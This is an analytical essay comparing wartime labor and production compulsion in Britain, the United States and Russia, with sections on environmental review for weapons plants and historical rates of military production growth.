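Building on an existing military base avoids some of these problems, because local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own land. A contractor building on private land nearby lacks that protection. Pollution permits can be required in both places. A government that needs to build quickly would therefore have good reason to choose a base, or a factory that already holds the permits it needs and can expand within their limits.

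### Is the review worth the time?

Critics of environmental review object mainly to its slowness and uncertainty. For a large plant, the review could take longer than the construction. Agencies also write long documents partly to protect themselves in court. The median impact statement reached 490 pages in 2016, according to the R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank. The median fell to 312 pages by 2019, but statements finished that year still took 3.6 years, so cutting pages alone does not seem to save much time.

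Defenders answer that most projects never face a long review. Only about 1 percent of actions need an impact statement, and opponents have historically sued over fewer than 1 percent. The Center for Progressive Reform, which advocates strong regulation, concludes that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay over a project's whole life. That may be true of federal projects in general, but a large explosives or rocket motor plant is the kind of project most likely to need the full review.

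Review can prevent serious damage. The government is still cleaning up the radioactive waste from Hanford. At the border, agencies assessed some effects before building, but officials and local groups said the department gave them too little information to comment usefully. GAO's *Southwest Border* describes blasting at a tribal burial site and barriers that changed the flow of water. The agencies could probably have avoided some of this damage without a two-year study by consulting people who knew the sites.

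Review may also prevent lawsuits or help the government win them. The R Street Institute found that agencies with quicker reviews tended to do worse in court. The Forest Service, one of the quick agencies, was 1.4 times as likely to be sued as others. These findings are correlations, and logging may attract more lawsuits than other federal work however carefully the service studies it. Since the *Seven County* decision, a less thorough review may also be less legally risky than it was when the institute collected its evidence.

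The strongest argument for review may be that it gives people a say before construction begins. In Big Bend, the government legally needed no one's approval of its environmental plans, but it still faced protests, lawsuits and landowners who refused to let surveyors onto their property. A hearing might not have changed the opponents' minds, but it could have helped the government learn earlier which stretches it would end up dropping.

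For a weapons plant, the government could avoid much of this conflict by reviewing sites before it has a product to build there. NEPA lets an agency rely on an earlier study if nothing important has changed, sometimes with only a short written explanation. Suppose the Department of Defense had already studied a rocket motor plant at three existing bases, including its likely emissions, explosives storage and water use. When a new missile arrived, officials would need to check only whether its motor used different chemicals or larger quantities. The original study would still take about two years, but it would happen before anyone was waiting for the missile.

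## Directing workers: Britain and the United States in the Second World War

On May 22, 1940, Britain gave its Minister of Labour the power to order anyone in the country to do any work. The United States debated national service laws in 1944 and 1945 but never passed one, and tried to steer workers through the military draft and the government's job offices. Yet the number of women in the workforce grew by similar proportions in both countries, and Britain had more than 2,000 strikes in 1944 despite the minister's power.

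### A power its holder preferred not to use

For the first eight months of the war, Britain left the distribution of labor mostly to the market. *Manpower* (Parker, 1957), the official British history, reports that war factories bid against each other for skilled workers and that some Midlands firms with large new government contracts paid piece-workers a 100 percent bonus.

Winston Churchill became prime minister in May 1940 and chose Ernest Bevin, a trade union leader who had never sat in Parliament, as Minister of Labour. Within days, Bevin wrote a first plan that would have made employers in some industries hire through government employment exchanges but gave him no power to compel workers. Neville Chamberlain, whom Churchill had just replaced, proposed adding that power. The War Cabinet chose Chamberlain's version as German armies advanced through France.

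Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in about three hours, and the government issued Regulation 58A under it the same day. The regulation allowed the minister, or National Service officers acting for him, to direct people to perform any service they were capable of, on terms the minister set.

Officials issued only 2,943 such directions in the first 14 months. Bevin believed that people worked better in jobs they had agreed to take, and he wanted fair pay, housing and food in place before he sent anyone to another town. He was also reluctant to force people to work for private employers.

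Officials later used the power much more, issuing about 1.09 million directions by June 1945. About 70 percent of these sent men to building and civil engineering jobs, often at remote airfields and camps. Parker thinks the power mattered mainly as a threat, because people usually took the job an official offered them when they knew an order could follow. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the number of directions how many people would have taken the job anyway.

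### A fitter and a factory under the Essential Work Order

By early 1941 officials had concluded that appeals to patriotism would not move enough workers. The Essential Work Order of March 1941 restricted both employers and workers in any firm the minister listed as essential. One member of Parliament said its purpose was to stop war factories from luring away each other's workers (Hansard (1942), the record of parliamentary debates).

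Suppose the ministry lists an aircraft engine factory in Coventry that employs a fitter paid by the week. It first has to check that the factory's pay meets recognized standards and that its welfare and training arrangements are adequate, though it can list the factory provisionally while it checks. The order then works as follows:

- If the fitter wants a better-paid job across town, he applies in writing to the National Service officer, who should answer within seven days. If the officer refuses, the fitter has two weeks to ask for an appeal. A board made up of an employers' representative, a workers' representative and a chairman then has a week to make its recommendation.
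- If he leaves without permission, the officer can direct him to go back. Workers and employers who break the order both risk up to three months in prison, as Bevin explained in Hansard's *Essential Work Order*.
- If the factory runs out of steel, it still has to pay him his normal weekly wage, as long as he is available and willing to do other reasonable work. For piece-workers, the guarantee covers each day instead of each week.
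- If the factory wants to cut staff, it needs the officer's permission and has to give at least a week's notice.
- If the fitter commits serious misconduct, the factory can dismiss him without permission or suspend him for up to three days without pay. He can appeal against either.

Bevin's answer in Hansard's *Essential Work Orders Appeals* says that appeal boards usually only made recommendations, but that officials accepted the great majority of them. Winning an appeal did not always get a worker's job back. In Hansard (1943), a member of Parliament cited a High Court decision that an employer could obey a reinstatement order by paying the worker's wages while refusing to let the person work.

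By December 1941 the order and its versions for particular industries covered about 30,000 workplaces and more than 5 million people, roughly three in ten civilian workers. Under the version for the docks, a docker had to attend eleven hiring calls a week and was paid for attending if no employer picked him. Bevin, as a union leader, had campaigned for years for steadier work on the docks.

Parker calls the order perhaps the most effective and least resented compulsion that Britain imposed on civilian workers. His verdict may be generous, since a recent head of the ministry's civil service read and criticized his manuscript. But the guaranteed wage helps explain why workers put up with the restrictions.

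### Older men, young women and the coal mines

In April 1941 the ministry began registering people by age to find those who could move to war work. It registered about 1.27 million men over 40 that year, but by March 1942 it had found only about 20,000 who could move, because most of the others already had important jobs.

Women were the larger reserve of labor. Churchill and Bevin both resisted conscripting them until voluntary recruitment for the women's services fell far short. The National Service (No. 2) Act of December 1941 applied to unmarried women and childless widows between 20 and 30. They could choose among the women's services, civil defense and industry. Only volunteers had combat duties. A separate order of January 1942 required most women in that age group to find work through an employment exchange or another approved agency, unless they lived with a child under 14.

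The number of women in the metal industries, which included aircraft and shipbuilding, rose from about 433,000 in June 1939 to 1.6 million four years later. It had already doubled by June 1941, before the conscription law. Parker thinks the public would have accepted the law some months earlier.

In 1943 Britain's coal mines needed about 20,000 more workers, and a publicity campaign brought in far too few volunteers, so Bevin held a lottery among young men due for military service. An official drew a digit from 0 to 9, and men whose registration number ended in that digit went to the mines instead of the armed forces. The scheme exempted air crew, certain submarine technicians and a few highly skilled trades.

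About 40 percent of the men picked by the lottery appealed, and the boards rejected 95 percent of the appeals they handled. By October 1944 the government had prosecuted 500 of the first 16,000 men, and courts had sent 143 to prison. The lottery gave the mines 21,800 workers, few of whom wanted to stay after the war. The "Bevin Boys" relieved the labour shortage, but the mines could build a lasting workforce only with better pay and prospects.

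### Illegal strikes that the courts could not stop

In July 1940 Bevin also banned most strikes. Under Order 1305, workers could strike only if they had reported the dispute to him and he had not referred it for settlement within 21 days. If bargaining failed, a national tribunal could impose terms.

Britain lost an average of 1.9 million working days a year to strikes between 1939 and 1945, about a third of the average in the First World War. The strikes were shorter but more frequent, and the total reached 3.7 million days in 1944. Miners accounted for two-thirds of the days lost that year. A quarter of a million of them stopped work that spring, as the Allies prepared to invade France, and the government gave many of them a raise while they were still on strike.

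Britain's wartime ban on strikes was hard to enforce. In January 1942 miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent struck over pay at a difficult coal face, and the government prosecuted all 1,050 underground workers. The court jailed three union officials and fined the others. Work resumed within days, after the company agreed to pay most of what the men wanted. The Home Secretary then had the officials released early. By May only nine miners had paid their fines. The local prisons could not hold a thousand men, and arrests would probably have caused another strike, so the magistrates let the matter drop.

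The government brought 109 cases under the order during the war, 71 of them in Scotland. Parker doubts that there would have been many more strikes without the ban. He credits the low number of lost days mainly to the workers and their unions, though he thinks compulsory arbitration also helped.

### The indirect American levers

Americans moved into war work quickly, before the government had much of a labor policy. The number in war work rose from 6.9 million in January 1942 to 12.5 million by July, according to *The Labor Force*. Higher pay attracted many of them, and men of military age also had reason to take war jobs because the work might keep them out of the Army.

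President Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission in 1942 to make the best use of the country's workers, but he gave it little authority over them. *Allocating Labor Supply*, a chapter of the American official history, describes four ways the commission tried to influence where people worked.

**Permission to change jobs.** Under local plans, starting in Baltimore in August 1942, essential employers were asked not to hire anyone from another essential firm without a "certificate of availability" from the old employer or the U.S. Employment Service. By June 1943 such plans nominally covered all essential industries. Employers joined voluntarily, and a worker who wanted to leave could get himself fired. In November 1943 officials turned down only 2 to 8 percent of requests in three large West Coast areas.

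**Referral.** In the most crowded areas, the Employment Service or an approved hiring office, often run by a union, sent workers first to the plants with the most urgent orders.

The commission set hiring ceilings, which limited the number of workers at individual plants. When employers had to justify their numbers, some admitted that they needed fewer people than they had claimed.

Local draft boards could defer a man so that he stayed in an essential job. Paul McNutt, the commission's chairman, had only advisory powers until Roosevelt put the draft system under his control in December 1942 (Time). Congress removed it from his control a year later. Congress had also told the boards to favor farm workers, and by September 1943 more men had deferments for farming than for all other work combined.

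The commission combined these methods in a plan for the west coast in September 1943. A Boeing plant in Seattle had hired 250,000 people since June 1940 but had only 39,000 employees in June 1943. Many war workers on the coast left because of poor housing and services. The plan did not reduce turnover, but it sent more workers to urgent plants and made military buyers consider labor before placing orders there. Placing contracts elsewhere probably helped the most.

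The government had difficulty using wages to direct workers. Roosevelt (1943), in *Executive Order 9328*, tried to stop pay and price increases, but foundries and textile mills lost workers because they paid too little. The War Labor Board approved some raises to help recruitment, but the textile industry kept losing workers until the end of the war, which mostly hurt civilian customers.

The draft was the strongest threat. From December 1944, a man who left an essential job without his draft board's consent could lose his deferment, and the Army agreed to take such men even if they failed its physical standards. The Army had inducted about 45,000 of them by June 1945. After a short time in camp, most accepted an offer to return to their old jobs as reservists.

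### Why the 1945 bill failed

In January 1945, after a German counterattack, Roosevelt again asked for a national service law. A bill from Representative May would have frozen men of draft age in essential jobs and assigned others to such work, mainly the 4 million whom the Army had rejected as unfit. The House passed it on February 1.

The Senate replaced it with a bill that would have punished employers, but not workers, for breaking the commission's hiring rules. Negotiators from both chambers then added penalties for workers. The House rejected this version as too weak, and the bill was still in conference when the approaching end of the war in Europe removed the pressure to pass it.

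The two main labor federations and the leading business groups had opposed the May bill. The War Manpower Commission disliked it too, partly because it would have put the draft system in charge. The commission had damaged its credibility by predicting shortages that never came. In July 1943 it estimated that munitions industries would need another 1.7 million workers by January, but employment in those industries was the same in January as in July.

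*Allocating Labor Supply* argues that Congress did not act mainly because labor shortages never held back production enough to force it to. It judges that something like the Senate bill would probably have passed if the war had lasted another three months. The American bills also copied only part of the British system. They concentrated on assigning men to jobs, while Britain also guaranteed wages and checked working conditions.

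### What compulsion added

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed before mobilization | 1.3 million (June 1939) | About 9 million (July 1940) |
| Unemployed in 1943 | 60,000 (June) | 780,000 (September) |
| Women in the workforce before mobilization | 5.1 million (June 1939) | 13.8 million (July 1940) |
| Women in the workforce in 1943 | 7.3 million (June) | 18.7 million (July) |
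| Increase in women | 42% | 36% |

The British figures leave out servants in private homes, so the 42 percent includes some women who already had paid work. They also count two part-time workers as one, which lowers the total. Even so, it is hard to see a large effect of conscription in the difference between 42 and 36 percent.

Britain took a day to pass the law that let it direct workers, but almost ten months to issue the Essential Work Order and nineteen months to conscript women. The United States did not design a serious system until September 1943, when it did so for one region, and it never passed a general law to enforce it.

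Compulsion probably made the most difference to turnover. American manufacturers lost about 8 percent of their workers in September 1943, a rate of close to 100 percent a year. A British worker in a listed factory risked prison for leaving without permission, while an American could usually get a certificate. Parker praises the British order, but he relies on his judgment of how it worked rather than a measured fall in turnover.

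On strikes, Roosevelt had said in January 1944 that a national service law would prevent them. Britain's record that year suggests otherwise.

Britain expected an invasion in 1940 and suffered heavy bombing, which made its people more willing than Americans to accept orders. It also started with far fewer unemployed workers than the United States, so it had to move people out of existing jobs much sooner. If the United States had started with as few unemployed workers, it might have needed compulsion by 1942.

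### What Washington could order now

The American government has less authority over workers today than it had in 1943. The Defense Production Act's wage-control and labor-dispute powers lapsed in 1953, and its priority power excludes employment contracts. A president who seized a defense plant under the Military Selective Service Act could put new managers in charge but could not order anyone to work there.

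The threat of the draft has also gone. The Selective Service System still keeps a register of young men, but the government can't induct them unless Congress restores that power. The President can ask a court to suspend a strike that endangers national health or safety, but this only keeps existing workers in place temporarily. A general civilian labor draft would need a new law, and opponents would probably challenge it under the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude.

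Employers are freer to raise pay now than under wartime wage controls. That helps a missile plant recruit, but the country gains little if the best candidates already work at another missile plant.

### Why skills can run short when money doesn't

British production officials wanted to allocate workers as they allocated steel, but the Ministry of Labour refused. A toolmaker with a family, a home and one particular trade was harder to move than a ton of steel, which could go to any factory that used that grade. Employers also often asked for more skilled workers than they needed.

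Britain stretched its skilled workers through "dilution", which meant giving the simpler parts of their jobs to people with a few months' experience. Engineering apprentices went on strike in 1941 partly because these new workers earned more than fourth- and fifth-year apprentices, who often had to set up the newcomers' machines. In 1944 boilermakers on the River Tyne stopped work for about three months after their employer put a semi-skilled man on a new American machine that they thought their own trade should operate.

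Suppose a missile parts plant needs one experienced setter for every ten machines and has 20 setters for 200 machines. The government pays for 50 more machines and uses a priority rating to get them early, so the plant needs five more setters. If training one takes three years, the plant can leave the new machines idle or hire setters from another defense plant, which then has 50 idle machines. A law that forbids setters to leave their jobs protects the second plant, but the first still can't use its new machines.

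The government can shorten this delay by paying for training before it orders the machines, or by having the experienced setters spend part of their time teaching, which reduces output at first. It can also place the order where suitable workers already live. This requires no power over workers, and on the west coast in 1943 it did more good than the rules on changing jobs.

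## Russia's use of legal compulsion for war production after 2022

In July 2022, less than five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin signed a law that let the government bar companies from refusing contracts for the war. The government also gained power over working hours in selected plants, and parliament soon added prison terms for failing to fulfill defense contracts. By 2024 Russia was making far more shells than before the invasion.

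The law may have contributed little to shell production. The state owned most of Russia's arms makers, some of them had spare capacity from Soviet times, and military spending had risen sharply before the law existed.

### What firms already had to accept

Most Russian military purchases go through the state defense order, a system of compulsory government contracts. Each year the government approves the order within a month of the President signing the budget. A head contractor signs a contract with the ministry or agency buying the goods, then with its own suppliers, who sign with theirs.

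Even before the invasion, many firms could not refuse state defense contracts. Under the Russian Federation's *On the State Defense Order* (2012), a firm that the state had named the sole supplier of a product had to accept an order if the price allowed the profit set by regulation. State enterprises and dominant firms had to accept an order if a tender produced no winner. Dominant firms also had to sign subcontracts unless they had sound economic or technological reasons not to. For key materials, the government could set quotas that producers had to supply to defense contractors at regulated prices. These quotas served much the same purpose as the allotments of the American Controlled Materials Plan.

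Russia's 1997 mobilization law added war-related duties for firms. Under its 2022 text, a firm may not refuse a mobilization contract that it has the capacity to fulfill, and the state compensates it for losses. Firms may count the cost of maintaining little-used capacity as an expense. They also register employees whom the army should not call up, much as American draft boards deferred men in essential jobs.

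Russia already had compulsory orders, material quotas and a way to keep skilled workers out of the army. It also had price rules that made defense work unattractive. Government pricing rules of December 2017 capped planned profit at 20 percent of a contractor's own costs, mostly wages and overhead, plus 1 percent of the cost of what it bought from suppliers. The 20 percent limit could rise to 25 percent if the contractor would invest part of the profit in production.

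Suppose an armored vehicle costs 100 million rubles to make:

| How the firm makes the vehicle | Own costs (million rubles) | Bought-in costs (million rubles) | Maximum profit (million rubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys most of the parts | 40 | 60 | 8.6 |
| Makes a third of those parts itself | 60 | 40 | 12.4 |

The second firm earns 44 percent more profit on the same vehicle. Karelin and Vaisman (2025), in *Practical aspects of using pricing features to improve the efficiency of state defense order suppliers*, recommend that firms consider doing more work in-house. Karelin works at a factory in Chelyabinsk, so the advice probably reflects real practice. But a rule that rewards firms for doing more in-house is a poor fit for a country short of workers.

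When the rules came out, the Federal Antimonopoly Service (2017), which regulates defense prices, said that firms would keep what they saved by cutting costs. But according to Karelin and Vaisman, many contracts start with a provisional price, often set at the limit of the available funding, and the final price depends on the costs the firm can document. A firm that has saved money may therefore get a lower price. Firms are more likely to keep their savings under contracts that have a fixed price from the start.

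### The special economic measures, step by step

Rumors of economic mobilization began in late spring 2022, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia pushes for economic mobilization amid war and sanctions* (2022). The Kremlin sent two bills to parliament in June, and parliament rushed them through on July 6, as Cyprus Mail's *Russia's parliament passes sweeping wartime economic controls* (2022) reported. Putin signed them on July 14. One bill added an article to the Russian Federation's *On Defense* (1996) and changed the procurement laws, and the other changed the Labor Code. The measures work as follows:

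1. The government decides to introduce special economic measures to support an operation outside Russia. It does not have to declare war, martial law or mobilization.
2. The decision can bring mothballed production capacity back into use for a time and release goods from the state reserve.
3. At plants it selects, the government can set special rules for overtime, night work, weekend work and vacations.
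4. Once the government has made such a decision, no company, state-owned or private, may refuse a contract to supply the operation.
5. Contractors can buy what they need for defense orders from a single supplier, without a tender, and can build up stocks of materials and components in the same way.
6. The parties to a defense contract can raise or lower the quantity, with a matching change in price.

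The last two steps come from *Special economic measures*, a summary by the law firm Lidings, which also calls the wording too vague to show whether the measures apply beyond the arms industry. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Come to your senses* (2023) reports that state buyers can change the quantity and price themselves. This difference matters to a factory that agreed to make 300 vehicles and then receives an order for 500.

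Wiśniewska (2022), in *Russia*, an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, judged that the law gave the authorities the kind of powers they would have had under general mobilization. The ban on refusing contracts is broader than the American priority power, because a US supplier can normally refuse a rated order for an item it does not supply, while the Russian article has no such exception.

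Wiśniewska wrote that businesses had to be ready to work three shifts, seven days a week. That schedule would run a plant for 168 hours a week, more than four times the 40 hours of a single eight-hour shift worked five days a week. Raising the existing staff's week from 40 hours to 60 would add only 50 percent more labor, so the plant would have to hire more workers to cover the remaining hours.

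### Prison terms, a council and nationalized plants

The government had already sped up contracting with an order of March 21, 2022, that let buyers sign defense contracts first and settle the price within six months, much as the US Army had done with land in 1942. In July a new law set fines of up to 500,000 rubles, about $8,000, for contractors that refused to justify their prices (Federal Antimonopoly Service, *Fine introduced for refusing to justify the price of defense products*, 2022).

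The penalties became much harsher in September 2022. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's State Duma introduces concepts of mobilisation and wartime in Criminal Code* (2022) lists four to eight years in prison for repeatedly breaking the terms of a defense order or repeatedly refusing a contract. The sentence rises to five to ten years if the order goes unfulfilled or the damage exceeds 5 million rubles, about $83,000. The longest sentence under the US Defense Production Act is one year. Russia's lower house adopted the package on September 20, just before Putin announced the mobilization of reservists, according to Ukrinform's *Putin signs law on sentencing Russians for desertion, surrender on battlefield*.

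Mobilization exposed shortages of basic equipment as well as weapons. On October 21 Putin created a Coordination Council under Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, and it met three days later. Meduza's *Putin to meet with military supply and logistics council* (2022) reports that Denis Manturov, the industry and trade minister, took charge of arms deliveries.

*Amid Ukraine War, Putin is Changing How Russia is Governed* (Rustamova and Tovkaylo, 2022) reports that the council could set supply targets, control prices and choose suppliers, and that its decisions bound both officials and businesses. On paper, these powers gave Mishustin more authority than Bernard Baruch had in 1918. The council had more civilian members than military ones, and the arrangement let Putin hold civilian officials responsible for failures. The Carnegie Endowment notes that he had used a similar arrangement during the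 COVID-19 pandemic.

One official told Rustamova and Tovkaylo that a company sewing car seat covers could start sewing uniforms. That conversion is quick because the same people can use the same machines. Sergei Aleksashenko, a former deputy finance minister, doubted that much had changed. He said the Defense Ministry had always "twisted arms, issued orders and set its prices".

Courts have also returned some privatized industrial plants to the state at the request of prosecutors, who typically argued that the original privatization was illegal. Like the seizure of an American plant, a change of owner adds no machines, but it may affect production indirectly by giving owners of similar plants good reason to avoid a quarrel with the Defense Ministry. The risk of losing a plant also discourages private owners from investing in expansion.

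### Ordering banks to lend

Legal compulsion of banks may have moved more money than any other kind. Craig Kennedy argues in *Russia's Hidden War Debt* that legislation of February 2022 gave the state control over war-related lending at the major banks. The state then directed them to give arms suppliers preferential loans on terms it set.

Russian corporate borrowing rose by 71 percent, or $415 billion, between July 2022 and October 2024, according to a summary of Kennedy's figures by CEPA, a US think tank. The increase equaled almost 20 percent of the country's annual output, and as much as $250 billion of it went to war-related business. Corporate borrowing grew 6.5 times as much as government borrowing, which implies that government debt rose by about $64 billion.

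The loans let a factory buy steel and pay workers before the ministry paid for the finished weapons. American V loans served the same purpose in the Second World War, but banks made them voluntarily. The Russian state told banks to lend and kept the loans out of its budget. If a borrower can't repay because the ministry's price was too low, the bank takes the loss first, and the government may later have to rescue the bank. Econbrowser's *The Russian Economy* (2025) therefore treats the loans as a contingent liability, a debt the state may have to pay.

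The $250 billion is an upper estimate, and war loans are hard to separate from others when a steel mill makes steel for both tanks and apartment blocks. Some of the other lending probably replaced foreign loans that sanctions had cut off. Even half of Kennedy's figure would be large compared with the government's own borrowing.

### From the invasion to higher output

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine; new legislation allows state-directed war lending |
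| March 21, 2022 | Buyers may sign defense contracts before settling the price |
| July 14, 2022 | Putin signs the special economic measures |
| July 24, 2022 | The overtime rules take effect |
| September 2022 | Prison terms for failed or refused defense contracts |
| October 21, 2022 | Putin creates the Coordination Council |
| November 2022 | A report describes some arms factories as having been close to bankruptcy |
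| April 2023 | An outside analyst still sees little growth in capacity |
| 2024 | Shell production reaches about 3 million a year |

The November report, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The barren barrels* (2022), also cited an industry source's complaint that the state expected firms to develop weapons at their own expense. The April assessment, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Military Industry Forecast 2023-2025* (2023), found that, with few exceptions, the industry could not significantly increase its production capacity despite the extra money. Plants lacked workers and lost money every year, and the Western embargo cut them off from components and machinery. Output could still have been rising by then, since a factory can add shifts without adding capacity.

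Wikipedia's *Arms industry of Russia* puts Russian production at about 3 million shells a year as of 2024, nearly three times the output of the United States and Europe. It also includes an estimate that Russia makes seven times as much ammunition as the West. The two ratios may cover different types of ammunition or different dates, but the gap between them shows how rough such estimates are. The article also reports that tank production has doubled and artillery and rocket production has tripled from pre-invasion levels, and that output of armored vehicles and drones has grown greatly since 2023.

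The claim that a Russian shell costs about a tenth as much as a NATO one may also be misleading. The Russian price reflects regulated profits, and some manufacturers run at a loss that the state or a bank covers later.

Figures for tanks and other armored vehicles often combine new vehicles with repaired Soviet ones from storage. Suppose a plant built 10 new tanks a month before the war and now delivers 80, of which 20 are new and 60 come from storage. Deliveries have risen eightfold, but new production has only doubled. If the storage yards hold 1,800 tanks worth repairing, they will be empty in 30 months, and deliveries will drop to 20 a month unless the plant has expanded by then. The same applies to shells, because factories can recondition old ones too.

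The July law's explanatory note cited a need "to repair weapons, military equipment" and to supply the armed forces. Much of the early increase in armored vehicles may therefore have come from repairs, which required mechanics and spare parts more than new factories.

### How much the law explains

The timing suggests that the law was not the main cause of the rise in war production. By Wiśniewska's figures, direct defense spending in the first four months of 2022 was 45 percent higher than a year earlier, but the ban on refusing contracts came only in July. Nine months after the law passed, capacity had hardly grown. That delay is about what one would expect if plants, with or without the law, had to hire and train people, restart old equipment and find new suppliers.

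The law also made the least difference to the big arms makers, the most important firms for war production. The state already owned most of them and could replace their managers, so a legal duty to accept orders added little to its power over them. Russia Matters, a Harvard project, describes the industry under Putin as a de facto command economy.

The strongest case for the law concerns private firms further down the supply chain. Wiśniewska explains that they had avoided defense contracts because of the paperwork, security requirements, low profits and trouble getting paid. After July 2022 they could no longer refuse, and after September repeated refusal could lead to prison. This probably brought in some suppliers that would otherwise have stayed away, especially suppliers of clothing, vehicles and simple parts, but nobody has published a count. Higher prices and prompt payment might have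 attracted many of the same firms.

Removing tenders probably saved time too, though it also made corruption easier, as Wiśniewska warned. But a two-month tender for a shell contract can't explain why a plant needed a year or more to expand.

Idle capacity seems to have mattered more than legal compulsion. *Russia's military-industrial complex*, a Swedish analysis from SCEEUS, reports that the Soviet Union produced 4 million tonnes of aluminum a year and used only about 10 percent of it for military goods. Planners kept far more industry than peacetime needed, which greatly lowered living standards. Some of the surplus plants survived on subsidies until 2022. The Russian government needed legal authority to bring mothballed capacity back into use, but a country without such capacity would gain nothing from the same authority.

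Arms plants raised wages to attract workers whom the overtime rules could not supply, and a job in one could also protect a man from mobilization. Russia relied on imports for some goods because its courts can punish a manager for missing a delivery but cannot order a foreign chipmaker to ship. Chinese firms sold Russia electronics and machine tools, and intermediaries in other countries resold Western parts despite sanctions.

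Money, old factories and stored weapons probably explain most of the increase in military output through 2024, and imports kept production going. The ban on refusing contracts was an additional factor. Directed lending deserves more weight than the ban, because without it the government would have had to openly borrow far more or buy less.

### What the buildout cost

The army and the arms plants were recruiting from the same population, and many working-age Russians had left the country. Civilian employers had to raise pay to keep their staff, which pushed up prices. The central bank responded with very high interest rates, but these mostly affected civilian businesses because firms with preferential loans were partly protected. Those firms also had the fastest-growing demand, so inflation was harder to control.

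The state also drew down its savings. The *Russian economy spring 2025 update* (2025) from SITE, a Stockholm research institute, reports that the gold in Russia's National Wealth Fund fell from over 500 tonnes in 2023 to 164 tonnes by early 2025. The part of the fund the government could spend quickly was then worth less than 3 percent of annual output. Kennedy thinks the credit risk from war loans had grown enough to constrain the Kremlin's war finances.

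In July 2022 Wiśniewska expected Russia's economy to keep declining and its goods to become more expensive and worse. Arms production grew instead, which is a reason for caution about predicting an early collapse. But the borrowing and spent reserves show that some of the cost was only postponed.

### What other countries could copy

Russia mobilized only part of its economy. Most civilian firms kept making their usual products, and shops stayed open without general rationing. The government could limit mobilization because the war was smaller than the one it fought from 1941 to 1945 and it still had oil and gas revenue.

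Another government could easily copy Russia's ban on refusing contracts, but its effect would depend on who owned the factories. An American missile maker is private, answers to shareholders and can ask a court to block an order, while a Russian manager has much less chance of winning in court. Even with that advantage, the Russian government needed enormous loans to get the weapons made.

Russia's mobilization law may be a more useful model for other countries than its wartime decrees. Paying firms to maintain spare capacity and agreeing in advance which workers will be exempt from the draft would both save time in a crisis, and neither requires weak courts. The drawback is the cost of keeping machines idle for years, possibly to make a weapon that is no longer wanted when the crisis comes.

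A newly designed missile would also have no stockpile of thousands of older copies to repair while workers learned to build new ones. Repairing old stock was Russia's most important shortcut. Without it, the first increase in deliveries would have to come from new production.

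## How long production takes to rise once the powers are in use

In May 2022 the US Department of Defense received money to replace the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles it had sent to Ukraine, and ordered new ones within 20 days. Officials first thought production could resume in 2023, but later expected the missiles in mid-2026 at the earliest. The United States had not bought a Stinger for 18 years, as Loidolt explains in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (2025). Some parts of the missile's seeker were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them, and most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired.

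Production reaches full output sooner when the product is simple and the factory is already operating. Even with every emergency power in use, a small military robot with a finished design would probably take about two years to go from order to full output in a converted factory, and more than two and a half years in a new one.

### How fast output has grown after a shock

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how quickly factories could make robots and drones if demand suddenly soared. They looked at how fast output of other goods had grown after sudden jumps in demand, and worked out how long it takes to build factories and which components would run out first.

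For the historical part they used the annual production multiplier, which is one year's output divided by the output of the year before.

| Case | Multiplier before the shock | Multiplier after | Years to grow tenfold at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.5 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 3.6 |
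| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 1.5 |
| World output of small attack drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 8.3 |
| US and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |

The last column comes from a standard growth formula. If yearly output starts at q0 and grows by a constant multiplier m, the time it takes to reach q is

years = ln(q/q0) / ln(m)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For tenfold growth, ln(10) is about 2.30. At the fighter planes' earlier multiplier of 1.25, ln(m) is 0.223 and the growth takes 10.3 years. At 2.8, ln(m) is 1.03 and it takes 2.2 years.

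Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases a shock raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The factor for drones was lower, at about 1.2, and the resulting multiplier of 1.32 looks too low for the small attack drones it is meant to describe. At that rate, output would take more than four years to grow from 2 million a year to 6.5 million. Ukraine's producers started from small workshops less than five years ago, yet the Pentagon official in charge of buying such drones expected Ukraine to make six to seven million of them in 2026, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime output* (2026). The multiplier may cover a wider group of drones, many of them civilian.

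A constant multiplier is also a simplification. American factories made 331 tanks in 1940, 4,052 in 1941 and 29,497 in 1943, according to *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. That averages to a multiplier of 4.47 a year, the figure in the table, but output grew twelvefold in the first year and by about 2.7 times a year in the next two. Growth in US military aircraft output also slowed, with multipliers of 2.5 in 1942, 1.8 in 1943 and 1.1 in 1944. Fast growth is easy while output is tiny, and growth slows as factories reach capacity and fill the military's orders.

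The formula also can't describe a product that nobody makes yet, because multiplying zero gives zero. A new weapon needs a factory before there is any output to multiply.

Current American plans to expand production of complex missiles are modest by wartime standards. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* reports that Lockheed Martin is to raise capacity for its newest Patriot interceptor from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030, under a contract worth up to $58.6 billion. Over four years, that is an annual multiplier of about 1.35, not much higher than the multiplier for fighter planes before their wartime shock.

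### Factories and parts

Denain and Rivière's best case for a factory is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. They think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if cost is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is usual. In most Western countries, building a plant on an empty site takes two years or more. Retrofitting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford, for example, converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

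A Western country that needs to raise production quickly therefore has good reason to look for old factories. The US Army is turning depots and arsenals that once made tank parts and shells into a network of drone factories (Judson, *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part*, 2025).

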